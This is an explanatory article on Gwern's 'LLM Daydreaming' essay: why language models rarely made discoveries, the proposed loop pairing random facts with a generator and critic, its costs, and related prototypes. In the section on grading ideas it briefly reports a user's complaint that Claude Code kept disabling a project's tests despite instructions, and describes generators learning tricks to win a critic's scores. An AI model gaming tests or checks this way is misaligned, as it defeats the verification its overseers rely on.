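# Gwern's "LLM Daydreaming": why language models rarely made discoveries, and the loop proposed to change that

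## Dwarkesh Patel's question and Gwern's diagnosis

*LLM Daydreaming* is a 2025 essay by Gwern Branwen about why large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had not produced a widely recognised breakthrough. They had already absorbed much of what people have written. Gwern argued that LLMs, unlike human researchers, did not learn from experience or keep thinking when nobody had asked them anything. The essay also sketches a program that would imitate this background thinking by pairing random facts and keeping any good ideas that result.

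Gwern Branwen is the pen name of a writer and independent researcher who runs the website Gwern.net. He argued early that AI would improve mainly through larger models and more computation. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in August 2024, but Branwen guards his anonymity, and the public episode is a re-enactment because he did not want to release audio or video of the conversation, as he explains in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. His essay "LLM Daydreaming" starts with a question from Patel.

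### The question

Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, released on 8 August 2023, he interviewed the head of the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei described how such models come to know so much. They are trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and predicting well requires knowledge. A model needs some arithmetic to continue "two plus two equals". To continue a story in which Chuck removes an object while Mary isn't looking, it needs to keep track of what Mary believes.

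Patel then asked what Amodei, as a scientist, made of the fact that the models had memorised nearly all human knowledge but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and that this suggests a cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and thought the models' skill was still a little too low. As for why their advantage in knowledge had not already led to discoveries, he said, "I don't really have an answer to that." In February 2025 the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the question in a post titled *Dwarkesh's Question*, which reported that Patel had still received no good answers.

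Patel gave the best-known illustration later, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 interview with the writers of an AI forecast. He recalled a man who noticed that the effect of magnesium deficiency on the brain resembles a migraine. Patel said that magnesium supplements then cured a lot of migraines, and he asked why a model that had read all the same papers could not make the same connection.

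The man was Don Swanson of the University of Chicago, and his own account is more complicated than the anecdote. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, recalls that in 1988 he reported eleven indirect connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency, all found by reading. If one set of papers links a substance A to a bodily process B, another links B to a disease C, and few people read both, the link from A to C can go unnoticed. But a few people had already tried magnesium on migraine. A 1967 book on the pharmacology of magnesium spent six sentences on the idea, and in 1973 a German doctor named Vosgerau reported that injections had quickly ended attacks in ten patients. Other articles cited Vosgerau twice in the next fifteen years. So Swanson partly rediscovered a forgotten treatment and partly gave people reasons to believe it worked.

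"Cured" is also too strong. *Magnesium and Migraine* (Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues, 2025) reviews trials in which magnesium alleviated migraine, but also notes studies that found normal magnesium levels in patients' blood.

The example still serves Patel's purpose, since the connection could be made from published text alone. It also shows why memory might not be enough. Swanson counted 9,284 disease terms and 32,726 substance terms in the index that medical librarians use, which gives over 300 million pairs. Someone who remembered every paper would still have to decide which pairs were worth considering. Swanson also tried choosing pairs at random. Of 846 disease-substance pairs, 789 turned up no articles, and the random draws led to eight papers that looked neglected. This didn't establish whether those eight had any merit, and Swanson left the experiment unfinished.

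In his version of the question, Gwern grants that breakthroughs are rare but argues that tens of millions of people had made serious use of chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which should have produced at least some examples. Given the right hints, the models could also combine information in ways that came close to insight. A reader who shared *LLM Daydreaming* on the forum LessWrong disputed the premise. He or she thought that models had already had a few insights, including a step in a chemical synthesis, and that what they lacked was reliability. Both were writing before the discoveries of 2026, so the diagnosis applies to the models that existed in 2025.

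### Fixed weights and the comparison with amnesia

Gwern warns that LLMs differ from human researchers in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters. He picks out two. The first concerns what happens to a model after training.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program compares the network's predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. What the model learns is stored in these weights. After the developer stops training and releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed, however many people use it.

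A model with fixed weights can still work with new information for a while. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* gives the example of telling a model one's favourite colour. The model can use the fact only while it remains in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at one time. If a developer adds a database where the model can record the colour and look it up later, the model can still answer after that, even though its weights haven't changed. The contributor asks whether this counts as continual learning, the usual name for changing with experience after training has ended. The newsletter Understanding AI defines the term as recognising new patterns in information met during use and forming new hunches about it, so storing a colour probably doesn't qualify.

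Gwern notes that a model's weights don't have to stay fixed, because a long-standing technique called dynamic evaluation keeps adjusting them while the model is in use. Developers didn't do this with the models they sold. He compares models with fixed weights to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories. As far as he knows, no such person has ever produced a major novelty, and he thinks this "may be an adequate answer all on its own". A mind that cannot learn stays close to what it already knows, and ideas that are already known, or almost known, cannot be very novel.

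The lack of known amnesiacs who produced major novelties is weak evidence that amnesia prevents such work. Gwern cites no search for them, and hardly any would turn up even if amnesia did not impair creative work. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people in recorded history have lived for years with severe anterograde amnesia, and that one person in a million produces a major novelty. The expected number of cases is then 0.1, and the chance of finding none is about 90 per cent. If amnesia made novelty impossible, that chance would be 100 per cent, which is only slightly higher. The lack of cases would be stronger evidence if the amnesiacs had been a large group of working scientists, but the injuries and illnesses that destroy memory often damage other faculties and end careers, so memory loss might still not be the cause.

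The comparison between amnesia patients and LLMs is also loose. A person with severe amnesia can lose track of a conversation within minutes, while an LLM can keep a long document in its context window and write notes for later sessions. But an LLM lacks the slow change in judgement that comes from years of work on one subject, and this arguably supports Gwern's conclusion better than the comparison with amnesia does. Amodei made a similar point in 2023, when he observed that chatbots have no long life of prior experience to draw on. How much this matters was still in dispute when Patel interviewed him again three years later, and Patel titled part of that second interview "Is continual learning necessary?"

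The last step of the argument, that nothing impressive can come from what is already known, has a counterexample in Swanson's magnesium paper, since every piece of it was already in print. Gwern can't really hold this view without qualification either, because the program he proposes looks for new ideas by combining old facts. A milder reading is that a mind with fixed weights can find a first connection but can't build on it, because it has nowhere to store it. On that reading, a good set of notes might replace much of continual learning.

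### Thinking that never stops

Gwern's second candidate explanation is that LLMs lack what he calls continual thinking. Human researchers learn from their own thoughts as well as from what they observe, and they keep thinking away from their desks and even in their sleep. An LLM computes only while answering a prompt. Gwern points to the incubation effect, in which people do better on a problem after setting it aside, and to scientists who had sudden insights from dreams. Most of his examples are more ordinary, such as thinking of a retort hours too late, suddenly wondering whether the stove is off, or noticing that one could buy kohl at Kohl's, the department store. He says the essay itself began this way, while he was writing about the aesthetics of video games.

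Incubation has experimental support. *How Freely Moving Mind Wandering Relates to Creativity* (2024) describes a 2012 study by Baird and colleagues, who gave people a creative task, then randomly assigned them to an easy task, a demanding task, a rest or no break. Those given the easy task let their minds wander more and afterwards did better on a test of divergent thinking, which asks for many different ideas in answer to one prompt. This is only limited support for Gwern's claim, because the participants had a problem in mind before the break, while the thoughts that interest him often concern things nobody has considered for decades. Doing well on a laboratory test of inventiveness is also a much smaller achievement than making a scientific discovery.

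Gwern suggests that such thinking might happen in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are more active when a person is not busy with an outside task. As Dosenbach, Raichle and Gordon recount in *The brain’s action-mode network*, a 1997 pooled analysis of nine brain-scanning studies happened to find regions whose activity fell whenever people began a task directed at the outside world. Marcus Raichle then scanned people while they let their minds wander with their eyes closed. According to Nautilus' *What Your Brain Is Doing When You’re Not Doing Anything*, these regions used more energy than the rest of the brain, and in 2001 Raichle proposed "a default mode of brain function". Two years later, a team at Stanford found that the regions form a connected network.

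Some of Gwern's claims about this network hold up better than others. He writes that it activates when people are not thinking anything explicitly. Mind wandering is one of its functions, but Menon (2023), in *20 years of the default mode network*, also lists thinking about oneself and other people, recalling one's own past, and handling language and meaning, all of which a person can do deliberately. *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking* (2024) recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 13 patients and found the network active both during mind wandering and during a set task, thinking up unusual uses for objects. *From rest to meaning*, a 2026 review, describes creative thought as an exchange between this network, which helps generate ideas, and control regions that evaluate and refine them. This fits Gwern's proposal fairly well, since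 his program also has one part that suggests ideas and another that judges them.

He also writes that neuroscientists took a long time to accept that the network exists. Early researchers did largely ignore the drops in activity, as *A reappraisal of the default mode and frontoparietal networks* notes. But acceptance came fast once the network had a name. *What we talk about when we talk about the default mode network* (Callard and Margulies, 2014) describes intense research within little more than a decade, alongside disputes over how to define the network and what it does.

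Gwern is too cautious about which animals have the network. He sees little evidence for it outside primates and possibly some mammals such as rats, but researchers have reported it in mice too, and *Mediodorsal thalamus and ventral pallidum contribute to subcortical regulation* describes its central features as largely conserved across a variety of mammals. This is awkward for him, because he also guesses that almost no animals have "eureka!" moments. If rats and mice have the network but not the insights, then the network isn't enough to produce insight.

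### The properties Gwern infers

From these observations Gwern draws up a description of the hidden process. Most of it comes from watching his own mind.

| Property | Gwern's grounds | Support from research |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary and unconscious | Introspection: nobody knows the topic until it surfaces | Mind wandering is a recognised form of spontaneous thought |
| Universal | Introspection: such thoughts can concern almost anything a person has learned | He cites none |
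| Hard to exhaust | Introspection: his own rate has not dropped over a lifetime, and few people report having no such thoughts | He cites none |
| Costly | Inference from the brain's energy use, and the guess about animals | The brain uses a lot of energy at all times; the share that goes to this process is unknown |
| Parallel | Inference: the paired ideas are so distant that the brain must try many pairs at once | He cites none |
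| Crowded out by focused work | "my personal observation" | Partial: the default mode network quietens during outward tasks |

The last row has the best support, though the match is imperfect. Dosenbach and colleagues describe activity in the default mode network as falling when activity in the regions that drive purposeful action rises, and vice versa. But *The Journey of the Default Mode Network* (2025) adds that the network's activity persists or returns from time to time during tasks, often at the expense of attention. Focused work therefore seems to reduce the process without stopping it. These findings also concern activity in brain regions, not how often people had new ideas.

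The case for parallel search is the weakest, because it assumes that the brain pairs ideas more or less at random. If the brain has a good sense of which ideas belong together, it would only need to try a few pairs, one after another. Gwern's own example suggests this, since "kohl" and "Kohl's" sound alike and are hardly a random pair. Some of his other examples involve no pairing at all. A person who remembers the stove, or finally finds a missing word, has retrieved one thing from memory. It isn't obvious that a single process produces all of these thoughts. Gwern does distinguish his process from the hippocampus's replay of memories during sleep, arguing that stray thoughts can concern the same day's events before a person has slept.

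After listing the properties, Gwern asks where the process is and answers "I don't know." He presents the day-dreaming loop only as an example of a possible answer that fits the list and is "not obviously wrong". The fit is weak evidence that brains work this way, because he designed the loop with the list in mind. The proposal for LLMs depends much less on the neuroscience, since a program that pairs facts at random could be useful even if brains do nothing similar.

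## How the day-dreaming loop works and what it would cost

The day-dreaming loop (DDL) is a simple program that repeatedly draws two facts at random from a store, has a language model look for a connection between them, has a model grade the result, and saves it if the grade is high enough. According to *LLM Daydreaming*, no LLM system worked this way in 2025, although building one wouldn't be hard.

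### The two prompts

Gwern suggests keeping the facts in a vector database, which stores each passage of text with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The loop picks passages at random, whereas people normally use such a database to find passages that resemble a query.

The loop sends two passages to the generator, the model call that proposes a connection. In his sample prompt, Gwern tells the model to act as a "creative synthesizer" and find a deep connection that isn't obvious. The answer can be a hypothesis, an analogy, a research question or another synthesis, and it should be speculative but reasoned. He asks the model to consider whether the two concepts are alike in some abstract way, whether one could be a metaphor for the other, whether they represent a similar problem or solution in different fields, whether combining them would make something new, and whether there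 is a revealing tension between them.

The finished idea then goes to the critic, the model call that scores it. The critic rates it from 1 to 10 for novelty (obvious to paradigm-shifting), coherence (nonsense to rigorous) and usefulness (useless to highly applicable), with a brief justification. Gwern sets no pass mark and no rule for combining the scores, so a builder would have to decide what to do with an idea that gets 9 for novelty and 2 for coherence. In his sketch, the critic receives only the idea and has no access to the store, so it could pass the same idea repeatedly.

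Ideas that pass go back into the store, where the loop can pair them with other facts. Developers could also train the model on them, which would give it some of the continual learning that Gwern thinks LLMs lack. He suggests training on the failures too, with each idea labeled as interesting or not, and then prompting the model for interesting ones.

### Pairs and repeats

Gwern thinks the loop only needs to sample pairs of facts, even though many ideas combine more than two, because it can build larger combinations in stages. Suppose an idea needs facts A, B and C. If the loop keeps any two of them as a pair, it can later draw that pair together with the third. It will miss ideas in which no pair is interesting on its own, but he guesses that these are too rare to be worth looking for.

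He also thinks old pairs are worth rechecking, because a brain changes as it learns, and two facts that yielded no useful idea last year might yield one now. This reason is weaker for an LLM with fixed weights, which will tend to produce similar ideas from the same two passages and prompt. Rechecking makes more sense after developers have replaced the model or trained it on the loop's findings.

### Telling good ideas from bad ones

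The loop relies on good answers being easier to recognise than to produce, a difference called the generator–verifier gap. Gwern's example is that laughing at a pun is easier than making one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) relates the gap to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, and to the question in computer science of whether every problem with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. But one team found no gap when it tested the model Qwen-2 on factual questions, though *The Future of Facts* attributes this to the model already knowing those facts well. Another team documented cases where models were better at generating answers than at checking them.

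Even a good critic has trouble when good ideas are rare. The following example, with invented figures, assumes a store of 1 million facts, 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per pair, and a price of $1 per million tokens. It also assumes that one pair in 10,000 yields a good idea, and that the critic recognises every good idea and wrongly passes only 1 per cent of bad ones.

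| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 | about 5 × 10¹¹ (500 billion) |
| Cost of one full pass | 500 billion × 2,000 tokens at $1 per million | about $1 billion |
| Good ideas kept | 1 in 10,000 pairs | about 50 million |
| Bad ideas kept | 1 per cent of the rest | about 5 billion |
| Good share of the ideas kept | 50 million ÷ 5.05 billion | about 1 in 100 |

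The loop can stop at any time, so nobody has to pay for a full pass. The computation costs $20 per good idea. But the critic also lets through about 100 bad ideas for each good one, and if rejecting a bad idea takes $10 of an expert's time, review adds $1,000 per good idea. For half of the ideas it lets through to be good, the critic would have to let through no more than one in 10,000 of the bad ones.

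This is probably what Gwern means when he calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial", a remark he makes in passing and doesn't explain. The generator produces an enormous number of ideas and the loop keeps the ones that score well, so even without any intent to deceive, it collects whatever kinds of nonsense the critic scores highly. Saving these ideas makes the problem worse because the next pass draws on them. In the illustration, about 99 per cent of the store is bad ideas after one pass, and about 98 per cent of the pairs in the next pass would combine two bad ideas.

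Real critics seem to have error rates far above 1 per cent. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that LLMs had generated from the scientists' own papers. They then gave three models the same instructions and rating scale. No model's scores correlated with the scientists' scores above 0.35 on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models also bunched their scores in the upper middle of the 1–9 scale, and encouraging them to use the extremes made little difference. A critic like Gwern's, which has to pick one idea out of thousands using scores from 1 to 10, would struggle to distinguish the best ideas if it bunched its scores in the same way.

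In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models as judges of novelty. When the models judged single ideas, as Gwern's critic does, the best scored 89 out of 100 at separating acclaimed human ideas from generated ones, and the weakest scored about 65. That test contained far more novel ideas than the loop would produce. Verdicts also depended heavily on wording. When the judges compared two ideas, telling them that reviewers had found one novel and the other not could change the verdict on more than half of the pairs. For single ideas, taking a majority vote of three calls instead of one changed the scores by less than five points. A model apparently tends to repeat its errors, so running the same critic again removes few of them.

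Other comparisons of LLM judges with experts had mixed results. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), the three best LLM judges' scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of two experts' scores, while the two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each other. That makes the judges look about as good as people, although an average of two experts' scores is easier to match than a single expert's, and a correlation of 0.59 still leaves about two thirds of the variation in the experts' scores unexplained. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts and LLMs compared how obvious various research questions were. Experts agreed with each other 60 per cent of the time, but agreement between experts and LLMs fell as low as 22 per cent.

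Training a critic on experts' ratings helps. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model this way, and it correctly picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69 per cent of the time. Conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only 61 per cent of the time. So part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about which ideas are good, and a better model won't change that.

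Gwern asks whether ideas should go to "oracles" for review before the loop saves them. The safest kind would be an external verifier that doesn't rely on a model's opinion, such as a proof checker, a program test or a laboratory measurement. These checks can show that an idea is correct, but not that it is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a project in which AI and then human experts went through 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. They classed 13 as resolved, but the solutions to eight of these were already in the literature. The other five, which seemed to be new, are 0.7 per cent of the total. Mathematicians had already picked out all 700 problems as worth solving, an advantage that the loop's random pairs lack.

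### Whether the ideas run out

Gwern expects the loop to keep finding new ideas, because each idea it saves can combine with all the others in the store. He supports this with a growth model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in which innovation continues at a steady rate, or even explodes, although people find the easiest ideas first.

Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats ideas as recipes made from ingredients. The number of possible recipes is huge, but most are like "chicken ice cream", as the economist George Akerlof supposedly remarked. Jones gives each recipe a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and assumes the economy uses only the best recipe found so far.

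After K independent draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K. Jones compares this to weather records. If the climate doesn't change and each day is independent, any of K days is equally likely to be the hottest, so new records become rare. If the loop had already tried 500 billion pairs, it would need to try another 500 billion, costing another $1 billion, for an even chance of beating its best idea.

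The size of the improvements depends on how quickly very good recipes become scarce. Jones starts with an exponential tail, where the probability that a recipe's productivity exceeds x is e^(−θx), and θ sets how fast the tail thins out. The best of K draws will be near the level that only one draw in K exceeds. Setting e^(−θx) equal to 1/K gives x = (log K)/θ, so the best recipe's productivity grows in proportion to log K. If K grows exponentially, log K rises by the same amount every year. The best recipe's productivity therefore also rises by a constant amount each year, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

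To get steady percentage growth, Jones assumes that researchers evaluate every possible combination of N ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or out of it, so the number of recipes is K = 2^N, and log K = N log 2. If N grows exponentially, the quality of the best recipe does too. With a somewhat thicker tail, such as the lognormal distribution's, the growth rate itself would keep rising, while a much thinner tail would produce only linear gains even with 2^N recipes.

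N facts make about N²/2 pairs, far fewer than the 2^N combinations of every size, so with pairs alone log K is only about 2 log N. If idea quality has an exponential tail, doubling the quality of the best idea means squaring the number of draws. A loop that tries only pairs would need to grow its store from 1 million facts to about 700 billion to do this. If it could try combinations of every size, 2 million facts would be enough.

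Gwern's point about stored pairs partly answers this. When successful pairs become new ingredients, the number of combinations grows much faster than N²/2 for the original facts. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an explainer on models of innovation, gives an example based on the economist Martin Weitzman's work, starting with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent are viable, they yield 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then make 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more. After a few more rounds there are 153 million untried pairs. If each cost $1 million to test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests.

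The loop will therefore run out of money to test combinations before it runs out of combinations. Even with a perfect critic, the first pass in the illustration would enlarge the store from 1 million items to 51 million, and a full pass over the enlarged store would cost about $2.6 trillion. If spending grows exponentially and the price of a draw stays the same, the number of draws, K, grows only exponentially, and with an exponential tail the best idea improves only linearly. The explainer similarly concludes that progress in Charles Jones's model slows if testing combinations uses up real resources. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, had already argued that growth is ultimately limited more by the ability to process new ideas than by the ability to generate them.

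Charles Jones anticipates the objection and suggests that people may discard chicken ice cream almost instantly, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that sterile combinations never enter an inventor's mind. Gwern's loop has no such filter, so it uses as many tokens on chicken ice cream as on magnesium and migraine.

Another difficulty with using this model to defend pairs is that Jones assumes draws are independent, so the value of ABC has nothing to do with the value of AB. In that case, if one pair in 10,000 is good, the loop would keep at least one of the three pairs inside about 3 in 10,000 triples, and it would never reach the rest. The loop does much better if good combinations usually contain good pairs, which seems more realistic. But the draws are then correlated, and Jones leaves that case for later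 work, though he expects his result to hold if the correlation dies off quickly. His paper therefore gives Gwern less support than the citation suggests.

### The daydreaming tax

Gwern calls the extra computation spent on this mostly fruitless search the daydreaming tax. He first gives an upper bound of 20:1, "based on the human example". He then writes that a good solution might cost "2 OOMs" (two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold) more per task, which is five times that bound. A few lines later he doubts that many users would pay 20 times more. He doesn't derive any of these figures or explain exactly what the 20:1 ratio compares.

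The 20:1 ratio may come from research on the brain's energy use, though this is a guess. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review that Gwern hosts on his website, estimates that goal-directed thinking uses only 5 per cent more energy than the resting brain. By that estimate, the resting brain uses 20 times as much energy as a task adds. This would explain why Gwern treats the figure as an upper bound, since background thinking can't use more than all of the brain's resting energy.

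It probably uses much less. In white matter, the brain's wiring, about four fifths of the energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) attributes some of the resting activity to the default mode network, but one neuroscientist quoted in the article thinks that most of the brain's energy goes to managing the body.

A ratio taken from the brain wouldn't transfer easily to an LLM anyway, because a developer can choose how many pairs to try. In the illustration, trying a pair takes 2,000 tokens, the same as a short question and answer. A developer who used 20 times as many tokens for daydreaming as for answering could try 20 pairs per question, and would find a good idea about once every 500 questions. With 100 times as many tokens, it would be about once every 100 questions. In both cases, the critic would also pass about 100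 bad ideas for each good one.

Gwern sees little room for savings. Running the loop in batches, or wherever electricity is cheapest, would save a little. Restricting it to facts relevant to the user would save more, but the most valuable connections may be the far-fetched ones, so users might have to put up with random output, such as puns and trivia about the CIA faking vampire attacks.

He thinks the tax could still be worth paying, and cites Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself and also searches ahead during a match. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training computation made up for about a fifteenfold cut in computation during play, until the search had shrunk to its minimum.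 Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training. His explanation is that a search during play has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might come up.

Gwern concludes from this kind of result that LLMs may have to become slow and expensive so that the models customers use can be fast and cheap. A company would spend heavily on daydreaming, then train a small model on the results for customers to use. At the rate Andy Jones found, spending ten times as much on training pays for itself once running the original model would have cost nearly ten times as much as training it. A popular chatbot might get enough use to reach that point, but a specialised research model might not. Gwern also mentions the opposite choice of paying for daydreaming about a particular problem while working on it.

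It is uncertain whether the trade-off carries over from Hex to new ideas. Jones noticed that a player with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a simpler game where the highest random number wins and one player draws twice as many numbers as the other. He said this might be a coincidence. If it isn't, playing Hex resembles Gwern's loop, because more draws give a better chance of the best result. But the rules of Hex determine who won, which gives AlphaZero a reliable signal to learn from. Without an external verifier, the loop's developers could not tell which idea was the best, however many they paid to generate.

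## Three rival explanations and the attempts to build the loop

Two guests answered Patel's question before Gwern did, in the April 2025 interview where Patel told the magnesium story. One argued that people make such connections through good hunches rather than sheer memory, and the other that nobody had trained the models to look for them. Readers who later discussed Gwern's essay online argued that a language model makes a poor critic. The day-dreaming loop could still be useful if any of these explanations is right, but each gives a different reason why it might disappoint.

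### Knowing where to look

Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that people miss these connections too. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but few notice that all four come from an old root meaning something like "luck" until they read it in an etymological dictionary. The connection seems plausible once someone points it out, but plenty of words that look related are not. If Alexander is right, remembering everything ever written doesn't help much, because something still has to bring two of the memories together.

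Patel disagreed and offered David Anthony, the author of *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*, as a counterexample. Anthony noticed that languages across India and Europe share words for things such as wheels and carts. People have had these for only about 6,000 years, so the languages presumably descend from the speech of a single group that already used them. Patel said that genetic evidence for such a group, the Yamnaya, arrived about a decade later. Alexander answered that Anthony had thought about the subject for years and had probably come across a few Indian and European words at the same moment. He thinks discoveries come from applying good rules of thumb until one happens to work.

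Anthony's case shows that people can make such connections, but not that they do so easily or often. Alexander's explanation would predict this kind of success, by a specialist after years of work.

Alexander then described a program much like the day-dreaming loop, months before Gwern's essay. It would go through every combination of words that a model knows, write down the ones that sound alike, and think harder whenever many of the same kind accumulated. He didn't believe anyone had tried this, and he expected a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of combinations grows far too fast to check them all. Chess engines have the same problem and use heuristics to choose which moves to examine. Alexander thought human heuristics were so good that most ideas that reach consciousness are at least the kind of thing that could be true.

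His word example shows how much money a cheap first test can save. A vocabulary of 50,000 words contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and sending them all to an LLM would cost about $2.5 million at the prices in the earlier cost example. An ordinary program could compare the sounds of all the pairs for almost nothing and send only the close matches to the model. Swanson's search for a shared bodily process was a comparable test for medical papers. Gwern worries about losing far-fetched connections, but such a filter may still be worth using, depending on how many good ones it would throw away.

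The post on Marginal Revolution that reprinted Patel's question gave a shorter answer. Its author had quipped in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." By February 2025 the same author found this "less clear". The quip is partly right, because most prompts don't ask for a discovery. One programmer who read Gwern's essay had sent a model more than 1,000 prompts in a month, many of them about improving website code, and doubted that more than ten could have led to a new insight. The programmer also doubted they would recognise one. This weakens Gwern's argument that tens of millions of users should have turned up some examples. But a user can only ask about a pair of facts after thinking of it, so asking still requires solving the search problem. The loop would let people ask the models without knowing the question in advance.

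### What training rewards

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, told Patel that training does little to reward models for making these connections. When a model can't do something, he asks whether it was trained to, and often finds that it wasn't.

The way models learn to predict text supports him. A model scores well by giving a high probability to whatever the author wrote next. If no author has written down a connection, predicting it doesn't improve the model's score, and may lower it slightly by taking probability away from sentences that authors did write. This could explain why a model can follow a connection when a user points it out but never propose one unprompted.

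Kokotajlo mentioned two other remedies. Developers could make the models bigger, although the growth of the previous couple of years hadn't been enough. They could also build scaffolding, a program around the model that feeds it information and acts on its output. Kokotajlo thought nobody had seriously tried scaffolding for this purpose. Patel believed Google DeepMind had, and Kokotajlo allowed that he might be right.

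Patel objected that discoveries are so valuable that companies should already have trained models to make them. Kokotajlo replied that the training environment would be "really gnarly" to set up, and Patel took this as a reason to expect slower progress. Such an environment is hard to build because a company can generate millions of arithmetic problems with known answers but can't do the same with undiscovered cures.

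Kokotajlo's rule is easy to apply after the fact, but models also do many things that nobody specifically trained them to do, so a lack of training doesn't tell us in advance which abilities they will lack. Still, if a lack of training is the main obstacle, rewarding a model for good connections should help even without a background process, and a loop built around a model without that training should achieve little. Training on the loop's successes and failures, as Gwern suggests, would provide this kind of reward, as long as there is a way to tell them apart.

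### Grading the ideas

Some of the essay's readers doubted that an LLM could do that grading. One wrote that people had already tried LLMs as critics and performance had got worse, because the generator became too closely fitted to a critic that was itself far from a good reasoner. This reader thought the failures were little known because people are reluctant to publish ideas that didn't work. The reader cited no examples, so the history is hard to check, but the mechanism is plausible. A generator rewarded for high scores will learn whatever earns them, including tricks unrelated to the quality of its ideas.

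Another reader pointed out that the generator needs no information about the critic. In the basic version of Gwern's loop, the generator gets no feedback, and the bad ideas that fill the store in the earlier cost example come from selection alone. A developer who trained the generator on the ideas that passed would have both problems.

Other readers answered that the critic could be "hard reality", such as a program test or a formal proof checker like those that confirmed several AI discoveries in 2026. The reader who had raised the objection agreed that successful systems usually have an outside source of information. One example was AlphaGo, which played the board game Go and could rely on its rules, as AlphaZero did in Hex.

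Much of human knowledge has no such check. One sceptic's example was theories about why the pharaohs stopped building pyramids. The sceptic added that a program could produce endless theorems that are provable but useless. In reply, someone suggested simulations and robotic laboratories for biology. These would let a loop test more kinds of ideas, but an experiment costs far more than a prompt, so something would still have to discard most of the bad ideas first. The loop also needs external tests that the generator can't tamper with. One user complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept disabling the tests in a project despite clear instructions.

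### Prototypes with chosen ingredients

Sean Goedecke, in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, describes a prototype he was already working on when Gwern's essay appeared in 2025. He began by giving a model two ideas and asking for connections. All five models he tried tended to give vague answers. Given fungal networks and touch screens, for example, a model might propose touch screens that make use of the networked nature of fungi, without sensibly explaining what that would involve. The answers improved when Goedecke combined only mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem to solve. He chose a problem he knew a lot about, which also let him recognise valuable ideas, something he had often been unable to do with unfamiliar subjects.

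Goedecke found it harder than he expected to draw random facts from a model. When he repeatedly asked for a concrete fact, he got the same small set, so he asked Claude Opus for twenty facts about one discipline after another and combined the answers in a file. Gwern's sketch avoids part of this problem by drawing passages from a database, though somebody still has to decide what goes into it. Goedecke also tried filling the prompt with poetry, prose and stray facts to imitate a person half thinking about several things at once, but the models answered as if the extra material weren't there.

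The prototype produced a few promising ideas that he hadn't thought of, and he would pay for a version that was about 30 per cent better. But he doesn't report how many ideas he had to read to find the promising ones, or what the same models would have suggested if he had just described the problem. The benefit of pairing is therefore unclear. The improvements he noticed came from narrowing the search and using his own judgement, which fits Alexander's explanation and the doubts about LLM critics better than it fits random sampling.

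In *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, the developer zby tested whether models released before Gwern's essay could come up with the essay's idea. The main ones were DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from January and March 2025. They worked offline from a fixed set of concepts, wrote a draft and then turned it into an essay. LLMs scored the essays, and the program set aside the best ones for people to read. The project displays five, three from the original experiment and two from a follow-up with different prompts. According to zby, the models independently rediscovered the mechanism, including the generator, the verifier and the feedback of good ideas into the system.

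This tests whether a model can link concepts but not whether it can select them, because the person who chose the concepts already knew which idea they should produce. A loop with a million facts in its store would first have to find the right ones. The five essays were also picked from the top of a ranking, so they don't give a hit rate. Still, the result counts somewhat against Kokotajlo's explanation, since models with no special training for the task made the connection once they had the right concepts. It also suggests that choosing the concepts is harder than linking them.

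*ReMIND* (Sato, 2026) also used pairs supplied by hand, including the periodic table and tarot reading. A model first gave a conventional answer. A second call, set to choose less likely words, produced a more adventurous one, and a judge then looked for a new idea in it. If the judge found one and considered the text consistent, a final call rewrote the idea clearly. Some combinations of models produced answers that GPT-5.2 rated as more novel than the conventional ones. But the judge did little to catch nonsense, since it gave most drafts the highest mark for consistency and mainly rejected those in which it found no new idea. Sato's ratings covered relevance, coherence and novelty, so they don't show whether any of the ideas were true or useful.

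### Interrupting a stream of text

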